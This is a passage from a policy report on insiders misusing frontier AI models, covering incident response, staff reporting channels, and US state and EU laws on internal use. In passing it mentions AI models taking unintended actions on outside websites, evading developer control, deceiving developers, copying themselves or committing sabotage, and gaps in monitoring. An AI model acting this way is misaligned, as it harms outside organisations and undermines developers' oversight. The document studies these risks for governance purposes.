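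The developer usually has to stop the misuse first. It can suspend the account, cancel every key and password the person holds, and end any tasks that agents are still running for them. Investigators may learn more about what the person is doing if they wait, but waiting is hard to justify if somebody could get hurt. When the suspect is an employee and the evidence is thin, a temporary suspension on full pay protects the developer without treating the person as guilty.

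The developer also has to preserve evidence before its systems delete it. Anthropic exempts flagged conversations from its automatic 30-day deletion. Investigators of a suspected insider will also need records of which files the person opened, what they copied and who approved it. Someone outside the suspect's team should hold these records, since an engineer who manages the logs could otherwise erase them. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, much of the evidence may be in the customer's storage, so the police would have to ask the customer for it.

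Closing an account does not stop a determined person from opening another. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic (2026) assigns internal labels to the groups it catches, much as security companies do with groups of hackers. Investigators can use these labels to connect new accounts with old activity.

Victims need to know quickly, because they may be able to change passwords, repair a flaw or warn their own customers. Laws set deadlines for reporting some incidents to the authorities, but a victim may need to act sooner. After its models took unintended actions on other organisations' websites, Anthropic notified each US government agency involved and briefed the White House, according to its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It did not name the organisations publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses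 in their systems. The same approach would suit cases of human misuse, as long as developers do not use the victim's confidentiality as an excuse to hide their own mistakes.

To fix the gap, the developer should close the route that the person used, check whether the same fault exists elsewhere, and replay the incident to see whether its monitors would now catch it, as Anthropic did with the three break-ins. It may also need an outside investigator, especially if senior staff are under suspicion. For its investigation of the break-ins, METR got an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to talk to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

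### How staff can report misuse

Coworkers may notice things that no classifier can, such as an engineer who suddenly wants access to another team's files or a manager who asks for a safeguard to be switched off without a written request. Delaney and colleagues recommend confidential channels for employees who believe that someone is targeting them. An engineer being blackmailed by a foreign agent is more likely to ask for help if it does not require confessing everything to a manager.

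Staff could use the same channel to report colleagues, but they need a separate one to report leaders. If a chief executive is misusing a model, a security team that answers to them may not act on a complaint. Staff would need a way to reach independent board members or a regulator. They would also need to know in advance which confidential details they may share, because otherwise the company could use its policy on sensitive information against someone who reports in good faith. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, after a dispute over such a policy, may make its remaining staff more cautious, whichever side was right.

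Outsiders also need a way to report misuse. Outside tips alerted Anthropic to both the contractors who used Mythos Preview without permission and the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. A public address for reports is easy to set up, but it helps only if someone reads the tips promptly and has the authority to shut off access.

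## What laws and codes require of developers

Most of the controls described so far are voluntary, but the largest developers must now explain to governments, and partly to the public, how they manage the most serious risks from their models.

California passed the first American law of this kind, SB 53. The governor signed it in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect the same day. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August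 2025, and a Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet them.

### Whom the laws bind

The American laws apply to "frontier models". SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines these as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training one, so its duties can begin before it has a model to release.

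The heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with a very capable model and little income is exempt from most of these duties. A model distilled from a stronger one may also need much less computing power and so fall below the computing threshold, even if it has hacking capabilities.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
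|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Large frontier developers | The same, for models developed or used at least partly in New York | Large frontier developers | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk"; the Code binds only its signatories |
| Does it reach models used only internally? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general and emergency agency | European AI Office |
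| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Outside audit of compliance | No | No | Every year from 2028 | Not part of the reporting duties discussed here |

In all three states, a developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Illinois deadlines come from McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill as it stood before the governor signed it.

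### Which harms count

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. New York uses the same definition, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* uses a very similar one. Because the definition includes "storage" and "use", it covers models that nobody outside the company has seen.

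The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by evading the control of its developer or user; or by carrying out, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

This definition covers misuse by people unevenly. An employee who has a helpful-only model design a nerve agent clearly creates the first kind of risk. An employee who directs the same model step by step through an attack on the banking system may fall outside the definition, because a human is supervising the attack. Someone who starts an agent on the same attack and leaves it unsupervised would probably fall inside it. This is odd because insiders' advantage over the public is probably greatest in hacking. The law's opening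 findings mention "malicious uses" and AI-enabled hacking, but the definition is narrower.

The definition also leaves out most political harm. It doesn't cover the change to Grok's instructions, which killed nobody and destroyed no property. An attempt to seize power with AI would count only if it caused enough deaths or damage in one of the three ways.

The laws account for marginal risk by excluding dangerous information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if it comes "from a source other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot excuse its model's advice on weapons by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same advice. Without this limit, each new model could seem harmless because earlier models already gave out the same information.

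### What the American laws require for internal use

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large frontier developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer "by internal or external parties". This is the clearest reference to insiders in either law, and it concerns theft and tampering, not direct misuse.

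The plan must also cover "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". This wording is broad enough to include an employee who uses a model to make a weapon, but the provision's only example is "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms", which concerns model behavior. The example does not narrow the duty, but if a developer covered model behavior in detail and its staff in one sentence, a prosecutor would struggle to show that this broke the law. Neither law mentions vetting employees, logging their requests or limiting access to helpful-only models.

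The laws may not cover access by raters and outside testers. A developer must publish a report on a model's risks when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. Neither law defines "internal use", so it is unclear whether the 50,000 people who rated Anthropic's models through outside vendors were internal users. If they were not, neither the duties for deployment nor those for internal use clearly covered them, although they were the group with the weakest screening. By contrast, giving partners a model for their own security work is deployment.

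Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, they can submit it through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Developers there can choose another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the state in writing. In New York, the state has to agree to the change, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

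### Incidents that nobody has to report

Under both laws, unauthorised access to a model's weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, even though a thief may not use the weights for months. Other reportable incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that hurts someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely.

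These reporting rules would not cover most of the known cases of misuse. Nobody is known to have been hurt when LLaMA leaked, when contractors used Claude Mythos Preview without permission, or when Anthropic's classifiers were off for its raters, so a developer could have kept all three from the authorities without breaking the rules.

The RAISE Act was stricter when New York's legislature first passed it. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that developers would have had to report theft, malicious use or unauthorised access involving model weights if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. That was a better rule for misuse, because a warning is most useful before anyone is hurt.

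Employees can sometimes report matters that their employer is not required to report. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. It does not cover contractors. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. It must share the reports with its directors and officers every quarter, except with any director or officer accused in them. This exception would help an employee who suspected the chief executive of misusing a model.

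SB 53's protection applies to reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. It does not list outside investigators, so it might not protect someone in the position of Tomek Korbak, who said OpenAI dismissed him over his communications with METR.

New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. Illinois requires an anonymous channel and monthly updates. California's SB 53 already requires both, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents them as an advance on California's approach.

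### A plan with no minimum standard

A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million in California. In New York, the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue in either state. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, $1 million is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A developer could publish a framework with very weak controls on its staff and comply by following it. The rule may even discourage ambitious commitments, because a company that fails to log some internal requests breaks its plan only if it promised to log them all.

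There are good reasons to leave the details to developers. Legislators would struggle to write technical rules that still made sense two years later, and a public plan lets journalists, customers and rivals compare companies. Both laws also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. New York's wording may make vagueness a little harder, since a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each one. But publishing plans works less well for insider threats than for other risks, because developers can redact details that would weaken their security.

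From 2028, Illinois will require an independent auditor to examine each large developer's compliance every year. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must be competent in model safety, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls "a self-described policy commitment".

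An audit could catch failures like Anthropic's missing classifiers if the auditor checked whether the controls in the plan were running for every group of users. It would help less with a weak plan, because auditors mainly check whether the developer complied.

### Does the EU Act cover models that stay inside the company?

The European Code of Practice addresses staff more directly. Its security appendix requires signatories to protect against "insider threats", though its examples are again models, which might copy themselves or carry out sabotage. Signatories must also describe all their security measures to the European AI Office and explain how they use a model, including to develop other models.

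It is less clear whether any of this applies to a model the developer never releases. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the arguments on both sides.

The EU AI Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which is a model plus the software and tools people use it through. The Act covers companies that put a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives its Paris staff an internal coding assistant therefore seems to be covered. For general-purpose models, however, the Act refers only to "placing on the market", and its definition of such models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a plain reading, an unreleased model is therefore outside the Act.

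Pistillo's main reply relies on Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act. Under this recital, when a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Staff can do little with a bare model, so developers nearly always connect it to tools, files and an interface. If doing so counts as building the model into a system and putting that system into service, the Act would reach most internal use in the EU.

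But the same recital makes an exception for a model used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exception covers an experimental research model, but it would be harder to argue that it covers a model that writes the code for the developer's commercial chatbot. Another exception covers models and systems made and used solely for scientific research, which Pistillo distinguishes from internal use in general. Location also matters, since an American company might keep a model away from its European staff, although the Act can apply if those staff use the model's output.

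Pistillo regards it as an open question whether the Act covers internal use, but thinks the provisions fit together best if it does, with a narrow exception for science. That seems the better reading, because the alternative would let a developer avoid the Act by using its most dangerous model only internally. However, this reading depends heavily on a recital, which helps to interpret a law but does not create duties by itself.

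The dispute matters less for models intended for the market, because the Code requires signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. It matters most for models that may never reach the market, like Anthropic's Model 2.

### What regulators cannot see

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines the European rules, the California and New York laws, and a proposed federal law, and identifies three gaps that could let internal systems escape oversight.

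SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to review a model's risks before using it "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively", so the scope of the requirement is unclear. The word could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. Any of these would be a poor test for misuse, because a helpful-only model used by a dozen testers is not in extensive use but may be the easiest of the developer's models to misuse.

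Internal models also change faster than the reporting schedule. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. Each new connection also gives insiders another tool to misuse. By March the system may be able to do much more, but the company might never have to update its disclosures if it considers each change minor.

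The third gap is that regulators can't learn about an internal model from customers, researchers, journalists and competitors, as they can with a public one. New York will require large developers to register every two years, but registration will identify the developers, not the models they use internally. The proposed federal law would let the Department of Energy demand code and model weights, but officials would first have to know which company to ask. The law's ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only when the model left the developer's control.

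Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes a similar complaint about California's law, predicting that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is a particular weakness when insiders misuse a model, because the only evidence may be in the developer's own logs.

Kwon and Casper discuss several remedies without endorsing one. A law could apply to any model that does important work, reaches sensitive systems or runs with reduced safeguards. This would target the risk well, but regulators would have to trust developers' descriptions. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify but could miss dangerous models and cover harmless ones. Reduced safeguards seem the most useful trigger for addressing misuse, since the law would then cover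 a helpful-only model however few people used it. Kwon and Casper wrote before Illinois passed its law, whose audits should partly address the verification problem in that state.

### The IAPS reporting scheme

In the IAPS guide, Delaney and colleagues try to fill these gaps with a single kind of report that would suit California, New York and the EU. A developer would decide what to send by answering three questions.

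The developer would first ask whether an internal system is riskier than anything it has released to the public. The system could be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes its behaviour harder to check. A helpful-only version of a public model would therefore count as riskier, but a public model with a bug fixed or one tool added would not.

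If the system qualifies, the developer would check whether its last safety case still holds. It might no longer hold if the means, motive or opportunity for harm had increased, or if there had been a serious and unexpected security incident. The developer would then have 14 days to send an update. The update would be comprehensive if the old argument had largely failed, and limited to the changes if only part of it had failed. A developer with no safety case would have to write one.

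Finally, if nothing had triggered an update for three months, the developer would still send a quarterly report. It could largely repeat the previous one, with new figures on matters such as access and security incidents. Its purpose is to catch many small changes that together make a system more dangerous.

The 14-day deadline would be a large improvement on quarterly summaries alone, because a period of internal use as short as Mythos Preview's six weeks can begin and end between two quarterly reports. The scheme would also have helped with the missing classifiers. Anthropic fixed the problem in April 2026 and told the public in August, but under the scheme a regulator could have expected a revised safety case by about May.

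Even so, staff could use a dangerous model for two weeks before the regulator received anything. METR's argument for testing before widespread internal use applies too. Delaney and colleagues expect a developer to argue that a model is safe to use internally, so the developer could reasonably finish that argument before staff start using the model and take the 14 days only to write it up.

The scheme has no legal force. Delaney and colleagues describe it as best practice beyond the legal minimum and acknowledge that reports are useful only if regulators can assess them.

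### How much should be secret

California and New York both exempt reports on internal use from their public records laws. California's legislature explained that disclosure could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The public will get yearly summaries of incidents, without names, from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

Under the IAPS scheme, developers could publish a summary of the risk that models misbehave, but would send evidence about insiders to the regulator in a separate confidential annex. Delaney and colleagues compare this to penetration testing, in which companies hire experts to try to break into their systems and rarely publish the results.

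Secrecy makes sense for details that would help someone avoid detection, such as what sets off an alarm or which logs nobody reads. It is harder to justify for totals, such as the fact that 40 people can use a helpful-only model or that the company investigated three employees last year. Publishing these totals would show the public whether access was growing and whether anyone was checking, and a thief would gain little from them.

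Openness has also been useful in practice. When Anthropic disclosed how little of some internal traffic its monitors read, outsiders could criticise the gaps, though the disclosure may also have shown a malicious employee how to avoid detection. If the figures had gone only to a state office, their effect would have depended on whether an official understood them and had the power to demand improvements.

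Illinois's audits offer a compromise between full publication and a report that only the regulator sees. The developer must give its auditor unredacted versions of the documents it publishes, though it can impose confidentiality rules, according to Wilson Sonsini. The law also sets requirements for publishing the audit report. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's controls on its staff work as described without revealing how to get around them. For insider threats, this is probably better than either alternative, provided the published version includes the failures the auditor found.
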